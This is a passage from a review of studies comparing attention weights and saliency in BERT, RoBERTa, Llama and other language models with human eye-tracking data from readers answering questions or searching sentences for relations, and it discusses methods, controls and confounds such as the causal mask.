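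In the main experiment, 102 Chinese university students read the passages in English, their second language, with 25 readers for each question. They saw each question first, then had up to two minutes for its passage. A correct answer earned a bonus that fell from 1.5 to 0.5 yuan as they took longer, and a wrong answer earned nothing. They spent about 42 seconds on each passage, reading 457 words per minute, almost twice the normal speed of native readers. They still answered 77.9% of the questions correctly.

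For each question, at least 26 annotators from a separate group each marked up to five key words in the passage. Another person then tried to answer from those words alone, and the researchers discarded the set of words if that person failed. A word's question relevance is the share of the remaining sets that contain it. If 20 sets remain and 5 of them include "Scotland", the word's relevance is 0.25.

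### From 144 weights to one prediction

BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa score one answer option at a time. The score of option *i* comes from multiplying the CLS token's final vector by a learned vector *Φ*, and softmax turns the four scores into probabilities:

*sᵢ = Φ · CLSᵢ* and *P(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)*

Zou and colleagues used linear regression to predict each word's reading time from the 144 attention weights the CLS token gives it (12 layers of 12 heads). With only two heads, the fitted equation might be *t̂ = 0.6a₁ − 0.3a₂*, where *a₁* and *a₂* are the word's standardized weights in each head. If a word's weight is 1.5 standard deviations above the passage average in the first head and 1 below it in the second, its predicted reading time is 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 standard deviations above average.

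The five-fold cross-validation split the data by passage, so the researchers always tested the coefficients on passages they had not used to fit them. The reading times are total fixation durations, averaged over the participants who answered correctly.

The researchers used only the transformer weights from the input that contained the correct option, whereas the participants saw the options only after reading the passage. A passage word could therefore receive a high weight because it resembles an answer the participants had not yet seen. The weights of the Stanford Attentive Reader, the recurrent network in the comparison, depend on the question alone, so they were based on information closer to what the participants had while reading.

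### The correlations

| Predictor of reading time | Questions answered correctly | Correlation with reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent reader, one weight per word | 47.6% | about 0.1 |
| Similarity to the question's words | 25.6% (spelling), 27.3% (meaning) | about 0.2 |
| Untrained transformers, 144 weights | | about 0.3 |
| Pretrained transformers, 144 weights | 37.1% | about 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned transformers, 144 weights | 73% | higher still for local questions, unchanged for global ones |
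| Fine-tuned transformers, plain average of the 144 weights | 73% | 0.3 |

The transformer figures are averages over the three models, which gave similar results. A correlation of 0.5 means the weights account for a quarter of the variance in reading times. Without a noise ceiling, it is hard to know how much of the predictable variance this covers.

Fine-tuning improved the prediction for each of the three kinds of local question. In their preprint, Zou and colleagues report p-values of 0.0002 or lower for these, and above 0.5 for all the global questions, which concern themes, titles and purposes. One possible reason for the difference is that the words relevant to a global question cluster near the beginning of the passage, while those relevant to a local question are spread roughly evenly. People with a global question also read the beginning for longer. The pretrained networks encode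 a word's position, so they could predict this pattern without having learned the task.

### What remains after the controls

After Zou and colleagues removed the effects of a word's length, frequency, surprisal and position on the screen from the reading times, the attention weights still predicted what remained with a correlation of about 0.3. When they also removed the effect of question relevance, the correlation fell to about 0.2, meaning the weights explained about 4% of the remaining variance.

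A journal reviewer objected that the original controls were too weak. The word frequencies came from a collection of 100 million words, compared with the billions used to train BERT, and the surprisal values came from a model that considered only the two preceding words. In the revised version, Zou and colleagues took frequencies from books and Wikipedia, the kind of text used to pretrain the networks, and surprisal from GPT-2. The new surprisal values correlated at only 0.59 with the old ones, yet the results hardly changed. Poor surprisal estimates are therefore unlikely to explain the remaining 0.3.

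The controls do not remove all the ordinary effects of text from the data. They describe only the current word, but readers also slow down on the word after a difficult one. Attention weights may reflect this delay, because deeper layers mix in information from neighbouring words. The effect of word length or frequency may also be nonlinear, and a linear regression would then remove only part of it.

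The relevance ratings are incomplete as well. Another reviewer pointed out that five key words may be too few, so the networks' remaining advantage could come from relevant words that annotators had no room to mark. When the annotators' choices were pooled, an average of 21 words for local questions and 26 for global ones had a relevance above zero, which leaves more than 90% of a 300-word passage at zero. Zou and colleagues reply that the key words were enough for people to answer most questions, and the published paper reports that people who saw only those words got 75.9% of the local and 67.6% of the global questions right. But this doesn't answer the objection, because someone searching a passage also has to read the words around the key words to find them.

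The researchers also report that more than 85% of the attention heads helped to predict reading times alongside text features and relevance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The analysis treated each reader's time on each word as a separate observation, so 800 passages of about 300 words, with 25 readers each, gave about six million observations. With that much data, even a tiny effect is statistically significant. Most of the heads in an untrained BERT were also statistically significant predictors.

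### Why untrained networks do so well

Zou and colleagues added the untrained networks to the paper after a reviewer asked which properties of the transformers were responsible for the fit, since they differed from the recurrent reader in size, training data and much else. These transformers, which had random parameters instead of learned ones, reached a correlation of 0.3, three times that of a recurrent network trained to answer questions. The researchers conclude that both architecture and training contribute to human-like attention.

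Calling the random networks' contribution "architecture" may overstate it. An untrained transformer usually gives all tokens nearly equal weights, because its random scores are all close to zero. Since the researchers summed the weights of a word's pieces, every head then favours long and rare words, which have more pieces, as in the palaeontologist example.

Small differences between tokens can also help predict reading time. Each token has its own random vector, so "because" gets a slightly different weight from "the" in each of the 144 heads, and the difference is similar across passages. Standardising the weights within each passage enlarges these differences. The regression can then combine them into a rough estimate of how long people usually look at each common word, without any knowledge of language in the network.

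Not every measure taken from an untrained network predicts reading times. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) tests a measure unrelated to attention, the depth in a language model at which a word is resolved, and uses untrained models as a check. On four collections of eye-tracking recordings, adding the untrained models' measure to the control variables changed the fit by less than 0.003 nats per word, and often made it worse. A measure that predicts reading times only after training is easier to interpret than one that already does so with random weights.

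### 144 coefficients against one

The comparison with the recurrent reader is uneven because the regression has 144 coefficients for each transformer and only one for the recurrent network. Cross-validation keeps the extra coefficients from raising the score by fitting noise, but 144 attention patterns can still capture more of what affects reading time than one can.

Zou and colleagues also averaged the 144 attention weights of the fine-tuned networks instead of fitting a coefficient to each. The correlation with human reading times fell to 0.3, and the variance explained fell from about 25% to 9%. Much of the match therefore depends on using human reading times to set how much each head counts. The researchers note that the fitted coefficients were spread over many heads, so the result doesn't depend on a single head.

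The plain average still beats the recurrent reader's 0.1. But the transformer average gains from words being split into pieces, while the recurrent reader, which has one vector per whole word, does not. Comparing the plain average of the fine-tuned heads with that of the untrained heads would settle whether the transformers' lead comes from training. If the untrained average also reached 0.3, the lead would have little to do with what the transformers had learned.

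### Reading stages and layers

Zou and colleagues draw a parallel between the course of reading and the layers of a transformer. In the human data, they compared first-pass reading time with the number of times people returned to a word. A word's length, frequency and surprisal predicted both. Its relevance to the question predicted rereading much better than first-pass time, which agrees with Shubi and Berzak's results for the OneStop recordings.

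On the network side, the researchers tested how well text features and question relevance predict each head's weights, and averaged the results within each layer:

| Network | Shallow layers | Deep layers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Sensitive to text features | Sensitive to text features |
| Pretrained | More sensitive to text features | Less sensitive to text features |
| Fine-tuned | Sensitive to text features | Still less sensitive to text features, but sensitive to question relevance |

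In all three models, the deep layers became sensitive to relevance only after fine-tuning. This is good evidence that training on the task directs attention towards the words that people consider relevant. It also makes sense mechanically, because the network computes the answer from the CLS token's vector after the last layer. The researchers use this pattern to explain some conflicts between earlier studies.

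The parallel with human reading is looser than the paper's abstract suggests. In the networks, sensitivity to text features declined with depth, whereas in people, word features had about as strong an effect in rereading as in the first pass. The difference between people's first pass and rereading is also one of degree. In the preprint by Zou and colleagues, relevance also significantly predicted first-pass time (p = 0.002), although according to the abstract, readers attend to text features on the first pass and to relevant information when rereading. The rereading analysis excluded words that were not reread, so it describes how often people went back to a word, not whether they went back at all.

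A more direct test would predict first-pass time and rereading separately from each layer's attention weights. If the parallel holds, shallow layers should better predict first-pass time, and deep layers rereading. Showing that the same features influence people and networks is weaker evidence, since relevance could raise a deep layer's weights on some words but lead people to reread different ones.

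### Practised readers, native readers and readers without a question

Three smaller experiments, each with 20 new participants, used 96 of the passages, with 16 questions of each of the six types. The last column of the table shows whether, according to the preprint, fine-tuning improved the prediction of reading times for local questions.

| Experiment | Readers | Question | Words per minute | Gain from fine-tuning, local questions |
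|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second-language | Before the passage, one type at a time | 457 | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | Second-language | Before the passage, types mixed | 298 | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| 3 | Native | Before the passage, types mixed | 506 | Slight (p = 0.041) |
| 4 | Second-language | After the passage | 225 | No (p = 0.814) |

For global questions, fine-tuning made no significant difference in any of the four.

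Zou and colleagues measured the question's effect on people by dividing their average reading time per word on the most relevant line by their average on lines more than five lines away. The effect was largest in the first experiment and shrank in each of the next three.

The second experiment differed from the first mainly in mixing the question types, and its participants read much more slowly. The researchers infer that participants in the first experiment had developed a strategy for each type. Practice could also explain some of the difference in speed, because participants in the first experiment had more of it. Those in the session on factual questions answered 200 of them over three days.

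Native readers were 70% faster than second-language readers with the same mixed questions, and about as accurate. They also spent less extra time on the relevant lines. Zou and colleagues suggest that skilled readers process an easy passage efficiently enough not to need extra time on the relevant parts, or that they give these parts more attention without looking at them for longer. Noisier data from fast readers could also weaken a correlation, but word features predicted native readers' times better than second-language readers', so noise is unlikely to be the main reason.

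The most informative comparison is between the second and fourth experiments, which used the same passages and the same kind of reader. In the fourth, people had 90 seconds to read the passage before they saw the question, and the fine-tuned networks predicted their reading times no better than the pretrained ones did. Any gain from fine-tuning in the other experiments therefore reflects the readers' knowledge of the question rather than a general improvement in the network.

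Zou and colleagues call this fourth condition general-purpose reading, and propose that a network trained only to predict words can account for it. But these participants knew a question was coming, and their bonus depended only on how long they spent rereading the passage afterwards, so they had good reason to memorise it the first time. At 225 words per minute, a 300-word passage takes 80 of the 90 seconds, and they later spent only about two seconds rereading. People who read for pleasure might distribute their attention differently.

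According to the published text, relevance didn't predict reading times in this experiment. In the preprint, Zou and colleagues report this result only for local questions (p = 0.228), while relevance still significantly predicted reading times for global ones (p = 0.003). The global result makes sense because anyone who reads a passage carefully looks for its main idea, so the words relevant to "What is the passage mainly about?" attract attention whether or not the reader has seen that question. This may also help explain why fine-tuning made no difference for global questions.

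### Is human attention optimised for the task?

The hypothesis concerns what the vision researcher David Marr called the computational level, which is the goal of a process rather than the steps that carry it out. Zou and colleagues argue that if a network trained only to answer questions, without gaze data, develops human-like attention, then the demands of the task are a likely cause of the human pattern too. They don't claim that transformers read as people do.

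If so, networks that are better at the task should generally predict reading times better. The gain from fine-tuning fits this, at least for local questions, but the results for the other networks don't. The recurrent reader answered 47.6% of the questions correctly and the pretrained transformers 37.1%, yet the transformers' correlation with reading times was about five times as high. The paper's statement that simpler models fail both to match human performance and to predict human attention does not account for the pretrained transformers, which do badly at the task but predict attention well.

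A reviewer proposed a stricter test. People seemed to read differently for local and global questions, so networks trained further on one type should predict reading for that type better. Zou and colleagues tried this and found no improvement in these predictions. They attribute this to the small amount of data, since they had only 520 local and 280 global questions, while the original fine-tuning had used 87,866. The extra training did make the networks better at answering the questions. ALBERT's average loss on held-out questions (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct option) fell from 1.16 to 0.76, which corresponds to a rise in the typical probability from 31% to 47%.

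Most researchers who link language models to reading times now use next-word probabilities instead of attention weights. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) notes that in this research too, larger models and models that predict text more accurately don't necessarily predict reading times better. Models newer than BERT and its relatives therefore may not match readers more closely.

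The optimal distribution of attention is also unclear. The same reviewer called the experiments a "somewhat indirect test", because Zou and colleagues never derive a single best distribution for the task. Instead, they extract 144 distributions and use human data to decide how to combine them. In the revised version, they describe their aim more cautiously, as testing whether a set of weights optimised for the task can explain human attention.

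The networks and the readers also had different objectives. A transformer processes every word of the passage, and its training rewards correct answers without penalising it for reading more. The readers lost money with every second. If the bonus fell evenly over the two minutes, a reader who took the average 42 seconds stood to earn 1.15 yuan for a correct answer, and ten more seconds would cut this to 1.07. With a 78% chance of being right, a reader would gain from those ten seconds only if they raised the chance by about six percentage points. An optimal reader would therefore skip much of what a network can process without penalty. Hahn and Keller's model does include a penalty for every fixated word.

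The native readers spent less extra time on the relevant lines than the second-language readers did, which the researchers explain by greater efficiency. If they had spent more, it would have looked like better optimisation. Both explanations are reasonable, but because the hypothesis fits either result, it is hard to refute without deriving how much time a reader of a given skill should spend on a relevant word.

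Zou and colleagues concede that a network may do the task well without human-like attention, because different networks can solve the same problem by different methods. If so, a network that answers well while attending differently from people is no evidence against the hypothesis. Resemblance to human attention supports the hypothesis only if it comes from learning the task. The clearest evidence that it does is the improvement on local questions after fine-tuning.

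## Searching sentences for a stated relation: from BERT to Llama

Three groups of researchers have compared transformers with recordings of the same 12 people, who searched single sentences for a relation named in advance. The reported correlations range from slightly below zero to 0.62. Because the readers and most of the sentences are the same, this spread must come mainly from which model each group chose and how it derived one number per word from that model.

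### The ZuCo recordings

For *ZuCo, a simultaneous EEG and eye-tracking resource for natural sentence reading*, Hollenstein, Rotsztejn and colleagues (2018) recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 12 native English speakers, who each read for four to six hours. Of the 1,107 sentences, 400 came from film reviews, and participants judged how favourable they were. The rest came from Wikipedia. Participants read 300 of these normally and searched the other 407 for a particular relation.

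The search is close to answering a yes-or-no question. According to Mouratidi and Poesio, the sentences came in blocks that shared a relation, so readers knew what to look for before they saw a sentence. Readers then indicated whether the sentence stated the relation. In a block on awards, for example, they would look for a statement that someone won an award.

The sentences average about 20 words, so there is no long passage to search. *The ZuCo benchmark on cross-subject reading task classification with EEG and eye-tracking* warns that people read isolated sentences differently from full documents. The answer was also usually yes. Wu and colleagues count 335 sentences (82% of the set) that contain a specific relation. If each of these appeared in the block for its own relation, a reader who always answered yes would have scored 82%. The readers averaged 93%, and one scored only 79%, so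 some may not have read very carefully.

### First layer, last layer and attention flow

Brandl and colleagues averaged total fixation durations over the 12 readers and compared them with several kinds of word score. Some scores came from E-Z Reader, a model of eye movements from the psychology of reading, and others came from transformers, including T5, which has both an encoder and a decoder. Another score was word rarity, measured as the negative logarithm of a word's frequency in a large collection of British English. The table gives the average Spearman correlation within sentences.

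| Word score | Relation search | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, last layer, average of the heads | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BERT, attention flow from the first layer | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| BERT, attention flow from the last layer | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, attention flow from the last layer | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow from the last layer | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| T5, attention flow from the last layer | 0.46 | 0.53 |
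| Small attention network, trained on the task | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Word rarity | 0.46 | 0.64 |

For the same BERT model, readers and sentences, the correlation is 0.09 or 0.61 depending on how the researchers extract the attention. For each sentence, they also picked the single head in the last layer that best matched the readers. Although choosing the head with the human data favors this method, it generally gave lower correlations than attention flow.

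Most of the match between attention flow and human reading attention seems to come from the first layer. Flow computed from the first layer doesn't combine any layers, yet it does almost as well as flow from the last. Every route down to an input word ends with a first-layer weight, so the first layer limits how much flow can reach each word. Brandl and colleagues conclude that attention flow makes transformers competitive with E-Z Reader, but its main benefit seems to be that it keeps the first-layer pattern when traced from higher up.

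The researchers barely discuss the small attention network, which has a single attention stage and was not pretrained as a language model, although it starts from ready-made word vectors. Its correlation of 0.61 on relation search equals BERT's, yet it classified only 67.5% of test sentences correctly, compared with 78.3% for fine-tuned BERT. Its Pearson correlation with gaze was also lower, at 0.44 against 0.60. Like Model C in the museum example, it ranked the words much as readers did but matched the sizes of the differences less well.

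People searching for a relation still spread their looking time widely. Brandl and colleagues measured this spread with entropy, which is highest when every word gets the same share. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy in bits gives the equivalent number of equally weighted words. In a sample where a uniform distribution would give 17 words, the readers' gaze gave about 10, BERT's attention flow about 12, and its averaged last-layer attention about 6.

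E-Z Reader, which had no information about the task, came close to BERT on relation search and beat it on film reviews. Its correlation with gaze also varied less across kinds of words. On film reviews, BERT's attention flow correlated only weakly with gaze among nouns (0.16), verbs (0.16) and proper nouns (0.12). The transformers did best on predictable words, while E-Z Reader still had correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 on the least predictable ones. A high correlation over a whole sentence can thus come largely from telling content words apart from words like "the" and "of".

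### How much the relation matters

A pretrained BERT that receives only a sentence has no input indicating which relation the reader is looking for. For a given sentence, its attention would be the same in a block on awards as in a block on marriages. None of its 0.61 correlation can therefore come from the particular question, although some could come from features that matter for many questions, such as names.

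Fine-tuning only partly solves this problem, because it teaches the network to recognise relations in general, but the input still doesn't include the relation the reader is searching for. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, shared a Nobel Prize with her husband Pierre" contains both an award and a marriage. Readers would look at different parts of it in the two blocks, while a network that receives only the sentence would produce the same weights in both.

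The 48 sentences that participants read both normally and for the search task allow a more direct comparison. Brandl and colleagues found that every measure based on attention flow, word rarity or E-Z Reader matched normal reading better than reading during the search task.

| Word score | Normal reading | Relation search |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention flow | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, attention flow | 0.67 | 0.61 |
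| E-Z Reader | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Word rarity | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| BERT, last layer, average of the heads | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, last layer, average of the heads | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Partial correlations, which estimate how strongly two quantities are related when a third is held constant, give a rough idea of what attention flow captures. Readers' gaze during normal reading and during the search task correlated at 0.72. When normal gaze is held constant, the correlation between BERT's flow and search gaze falls from 0.62 to about 0.25. When search gaze is held constant, the correlation between flow and normal gaze falls from 0.69 to about 0.45. Attention flow therefore has more in common with normal reading than with how the search task changed gaze, although noise in the gaze data makes both estimates uncertain.

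The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern. After fine-tuning, the averaged last layer matched relation search better than it matched normal reading. This fits what Zou and colleagues found with exam passages, where deep layers became sensitive to question relevance only after fine-tuning. The correlation is low and comes from 48 sentences, so it is weak evidence, but it may explain why fine-tuning left attention flow almost unchanged. If fine-tuning mostly alters the later layers, a measure that depends heavily on the first layer will not reflect the change.

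The drop from normal reading to relation search might also have a simpler cause. Hahn and Keller's readers skipped more words when they knew the question, and Brandl and Hollenstein found a weaker match with BERT among people who skip more. If the ZuCo readers also skipped more during the search, their averages would be noisier because they would include fewer fixations. Separate noise ceilings for the two conditions would show how much of the drop this explains.

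### Gradient saliency and fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues used gradient saliency, which measures how sensitive an output is to each word, and compared networks at three stages of training. They also included early decoders, namely GPT-2 in two sizes and OPT, a model from Meta. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT. These are their Spearman correlations with the averaged readers on relation search:

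| Model | Type | Untrained | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | Encoder | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| BERT large | Encoder | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| RoBERTa | Encoder | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| DistilBERT | Encoder | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 base | Decoder | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| GPT-2 large | Decoder | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| OPT | Decoder | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Pretraining accounts for most of the match. For BERT base, it raised the correlation by 0.43, and fine-tuning added another 0.02. Splitting long words into pieces and adding up the pieces' scores explains little of the result, as the low values for untrained networks show. On the exam passages, by contrast, untrained networks reached 0.3 with the help of 144 fitted coefficients.

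The pretrained result is little evidence about relations, because a pretrained network has no output for them. To classify sentences, it needs a new output layer, which starts with random weights, so the gradient of the "correct" relation is at first the gradient of an arbitrary output. This gradient still correlates with gaze at 0.51, which suggests that some words strongly influence BERT's summary of a sentence regardless of what the summary is used for, and that people tend to look at these words.

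Wu and colleagues conclude that task specificity is crucial. On relation search, this holds better for the decoders, which gained 0.07 to 0.09 from fine-tuning, than for the encoders, whose changes ranged from −0.04 to 0.05. BERT base gained more on film reviews.

Their fine-tuning may have been too limited to test the idea properly. They trained on 80% of their 889 sentences, and the resulting networks chose the right relation among nine only 53% to 61% of the time. The participants had an easier task, since they only had to confirm or reject one relation. A network that received the relation's name with each sentence and answered yes or no would be doing a task closer to theirs.

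The apparent conflict with Brandl and colleagues over the effect of fine-tuning is also small for BERT base on this task. After fine-tuning, the model's correlation with human attention fell by 0.01 when measured with attention flow and rose by 0.02 when measured with saliency. The two groups used different sentences and a different number of training examples, so a difference of 0.03 needs no special explanation.

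Wu and colleagues also compared BERT's scores with each reader separately. On relation search, the correlation with individual readers averaged 0.34, compared with 0.53 for the averaged readers. The gap on film reviews was about as large. Wu and colleagues had expected the networks to match accurate readers better, but found no such pattern. The most accurate reader in the search task (97%) had the lowest correlation with BERT, 0.24, while the least accurate (79%) had 0.40. These two cases don't establish the opposite trend, since only 11 readers had usable data.

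### BERT and Llama with the same instructions

Mouratidi and Poesio used BERT and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a decoder released in 2024. For both models, the instructions before each sentence included the name of the relation.

The researchers used six measures of gaze: first fixation duration, first-pass reading time, total fixation duration, number of fixations, pupil size, and a composite that captures as much of the variation in the other five as possible. The table shows the average correlation over all six.

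| Word score | Normal reading | Relation search |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, first layer | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| BERT, gradient saliency | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Llama, best layer (the second) | 0.40 | similar |
| Llama, attention flow | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Llama, gradient saliency | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The BERT results agree well with earlier work. Attention flow on relation search is close to the 0.61 that Brandl and colleagues found, and saliency equals the 0.53 that Wu and colleagues found, although that figure came from a fine-tuned model. In 2021, Nora Hollenstein and Lisa Beinborn reported about the same value for saliency in normal reading as Mouratidi and Poesio did. They also found that saliency matched fixation durations better than attention did, but they used raw attention, not attention flow.

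The choice of gaze measure made almost no difference for BERT. The standard deviation over the six measures was at most 0.02, and the composite accounted for 94% of their variance in normal reading and 97% in relation search. This is probably because a skipped word has no fixation duration, fixation count or pupil size. If the averages count these missing values as zeros, they all largely reflect how many of the 12 readers looked at the word. First-pass and total reading time can separate effects of the question in long passages, such as those in the OneStop recordings, but averages over isolated sentences may hide such differences.

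Mouratidi and Poesio then tested whether attention helps predict gaze beyond the ordinary properties of words. They fitted regressions with word length, frequency, surprisal and whether the word is a function or content word, then added one attention measure at a time. Each of the three BERT measures improved predictions on the held-out 20% of the data. The regression with attention flow did best, explaining about half of the variance.

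For Llama, raw attention and saliency also improved the predictions, and the regressions with raw attention explained 30% to 40% of the variance. Attention flow significantly improved them only for the individual gaze measures in normal reading. In relation search, raw attention and word length were about equally important predictors, while the coefficients for flow and saliency were not significant. Llama's attention thus contains some information about gaze that these word properties don't provide, even though its direct correlation with gaze is modest.

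The two models' attention also relates differently to word properties. BERT attends more to long words, rare words and content words, much as readers do. Llama's raw attention shows the same tendencies more weakly, and all three Llama measures correlate more with surprisal than with any other word property.

The regressions omit a word's position in the sentence. This omission matters much more for Llama than for BERT, because position affects a decoder's scores even when the words are equally important.

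### How the causal mask affects the scores

In a decoder, the causal mask hides later tokens from each token. Suppose a two-layer decoder reads four words, and each word divides its attention equally among itself and the words before it, regardless of meaning. In each layer, the first word receives 1 from itself, 1/2 from the second word, 1/3 from the third and 1/4 from the fourth, or about 2.08 in total. The fourth word receives only the 1/4 it gives itself.

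The other two kinds of score have the same problem. With attention flow, four routes lead from the fourth word at the top to the first word at the bottom, but only one leads to the fourth word, and each carries 1/4. With saliency averaged over all outputs, the first word can affect four outputs and the fourth only one. Assuming that each effect is equally large, the scores, rescaled to sum to 1, are:

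| Measure | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention received in one layer | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Attention flow | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Saliency, averaged over outputs | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| An encoder, all three measures | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

This slope remains when instructions come first. If 20 instruction tokens precede the four words, the words still receive attention scores of 0.41, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 in one layer. A reader searching for an award mentioned at the end of the sentence would look mostly there, while these scores are highest at the beginning.

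Mouratidi and Poesio computed saliency with each token as the target in turn, and describe no correction for position. Wu and colleagues took the gradient of a single classification, which in a decoder comes after the whole sentence, so every word can affect it. This difference may be why GPT-2 large reached 0.52 on relation search with Wu and colleagues' method, while the much newer Llama reached 0.18 with Mouratidi and Poesio's. On this task, the fine-tuned decoders averaged 0.49 and the fine-tuned encoders 0.48. A decoder can therefore match readers about as well as an encoder does despite its causal mask, at least with saliency.

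### Attention to the first token

Decoders also place much of their attention weight on the first token. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* reports that in one DeepSeek measurement, an average of 79% of later words' attention went to the first word of the sentence.

A large weight on the first token probably wasn't the main problem for Llama's raw attention in the ZuCo comparison. That token belonged to the instructions, and Mouratidi and Poesio compared gaze only with the weights on the sentence's words. Dropping a weight outside the sentence doesn't change the ranking of the words inside it.

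Heavy attention on the first token can do more damage to attention flow. In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself, so any flow that enters it never reaches another word. If the last word places 79% of its attention on the first token, at most 21% remains for routes to all the other words, before any correction for the residual connection. BERT also puts heavy weight on artificial tokens, but these can attend to the whole text, so flow that enters them can continue to any word in the layer below.

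Mouratidi and Poesio adapted attention flow to Llama by allowing only the routes that the causal mask permits and by applying a position-based weighting from *Attention Flows for General Transformers* to offset the advantage of early tokens. If the weighting is too weak, early words still rank too high, and if it is too strong, late words do. Real attention is also far from the equal weights in the example, so a fixed correction may suit some sentences and not others. Mouratidi and Poesio suggest that correcting for position may dilute the signal. The slightly negative correlation in normal reading is therefore weak evidence that Llama attends to different words than people do.

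### Training, size and instructions

Position can't explain everything, since a difference might have remained even if researchers had extracted the scores perfectly. Mouratidi and Poesio propose two other causes. One is pretraining, since filling in missing words may resemble comprehension more closely than predicting the next word does. The correlation between Llama's attention and surprisal fits this idea. The other is size, since Llama has about 70 times as many parameters as BERT base, which has 110 million.

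The figures from Wu and colleagues help to separate these explanations. GPT-2 base is about as large as BERT base but, like Llama, was trained to predict the next word. Before fine-tuning, its saliency correlated at 0.37 with gaze on relation search, compared with 0.51 for BERT. After fine-tuning, the figures were 0.46 and 0.53. GPT-2 matches gaze less closely than BERT despite their similar size, but the gap is much smaller than the one between BERT and Llama. GPT-2 and BERT also differ in their training texts and in how they split words, so next-word prediction may not be the cause of GPT-2's lower correlations.

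The instructions may have had little effect on Llama, because Mouratidi and Poesio used the pretrained model, which had not been further trained to follow instructions. In *Scaling, but not instruction tuning, increases large language models' alignment with language*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested how instructions affect attention in an earlier generation of Llama models. They put "Please translate this sentence into German:" or "Please paraphrase this sentence:" before each sentence and measured how much the attention among the sentence's own words changed.

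Instructions changed the attention of instruction-tuned models significantly more than that of pretrained models, which showed no particular sensitivity to them. Five random words in front of the sentence produced no such difference. A pretrained Llama may therefore have processed the ZuCo sentences in much the same way whichever relation the instructions named. Testing the instruction-tuned version would show whether the low correlations on relation search come from Llama's attention in general or from the pretrained model's failure to follow the instructions.

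### Newer models in other reading tasks

Recent comparisons with larger language models mostly concern tasks other than question answering. Their results can show how decoders compare with human readers, but not whether a question directs both to the same words.

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, 24 people read a prompt and two chatbot responses, rated each response and chose the one they preferred. The researchers compared total fixation duration and two other gaze measures with attention in BERT, RoBERTa, several Llama models, Mistral and three reward models (models trained to score responses). Even when they used each model's best layer, encoders matched gaze better than decoders. Encoders matched best in the first layer, while decoders generally did so in the middle and upper layers. Comparing every model's first layer would therefore have made the decoders look worse.

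Llama 3 and 3.1 matched readers less well than Llama 2, even though they are more capable. The way the models split words may partly explain this. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for Llama 2, so it splits fewer words into pieces. The researchers added up the weights of each word's pieces, and total fixation duration correlated with word length at 0.43. A model that splits more words therefore gets some of its agreement with readers from its tokenizer.

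Instruction tuning didn't generally help here either, as the pretrained Llama 3.1 matched readers better than its instruction-tuned version. But the reward models matched gaze better when their input included the prompt as well as the response, and the participants had also read the prompt first. Of these results, this one is closest to question answering because many prompts are questions, although the readers had to judge the answer rather than find it. Adding the prompt also changes the positions of the words and moves the first token out of the response, so the gain may not come from the prompt's meaning.

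Gao and colleagues used recordings of 50 people reading five science articles, one sentence at a time, in a brain scanner. They counted how often readers' eyes jumped from each word back to each earlier word, rather than measuring how long readers looked at each word. This approach suits decoders better because a decoder's attention weights also link each word to earlier ones. The comparison covers 7,388 word pairs and avoids adding up the weights that each word receives.

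They first removed each word's attention to the first word, to the preceding word and to itself. They call these patterns trivial because all the models show them and the readers' eye movements don't. They then used all the attention heads in a layer to predict the backward jumps. Predictions improved as Llama grew from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, but instruction tuning made no difference. GPT-2 did worst, with no significant difference among its four sizes.

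This seems to contradict the *OASST-ETC* result, where model size had little effect and newer Llama models did worse, but the two comparisons measure different things. A model could become better at predicting which earlier word a reader returns to without becoming better at predicting total looking time. Larger models also have more attention heads, a difference Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The largest Llama has 64 per layer and the smallest has 32, so the regression has more predictors for the larger model.

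After each article, the participants answered ten comprehension questions. Gao and colleagues checked whether people began to read with these questions in mind, which might have brought them closer to the instruction-tuned models as the session went on, but found no such change. The participants didn't see the questions in advance, so this result is weak evidence about how people read to find a particular answer.

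Using the same recordings, *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* compares each vision-language model with the text-only model it was built from, giving both only text. The researchers chose the layer and fitted the regression on four articles, then predicted the backward jumps in the fifth. Testing on a separate article guards against a larger set of predictors seeming better because it fits noise.

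The vision-language versions of Qwen2 and DeepSeek predicted the jumps slightly better than their text-only counterparts. A third pair, Mistral and Idefics2, showed no significant difference. Idefics2 differed less from its parent model because its developers had adjusted the language part only lightly. The vision-language models had also processed much more text during their additional training, so their advantage may not come from images.

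## Does training on human gaze improve answers?

Training a network to attend more as people do is a direct test of whether its answers would improve. A correlation between accuracy and similarity to human gaze, like the one in the film-plot comparison, can't show whether they would. Few researchers have tried such training with questions about text. *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (2026), a survey of reading datasets, lists one example for question answering, the experiment by Malmaud and colleagues.

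### Predicting reading time alongside the answer

Malmaud and colleagues trained RoBERTa to do two things at once: choose the answer to a OneStop question and predict how long people had looked at each word of the paragraph. The loss combines the two:

*L = (1 − α)L_QA + αL_gaze*

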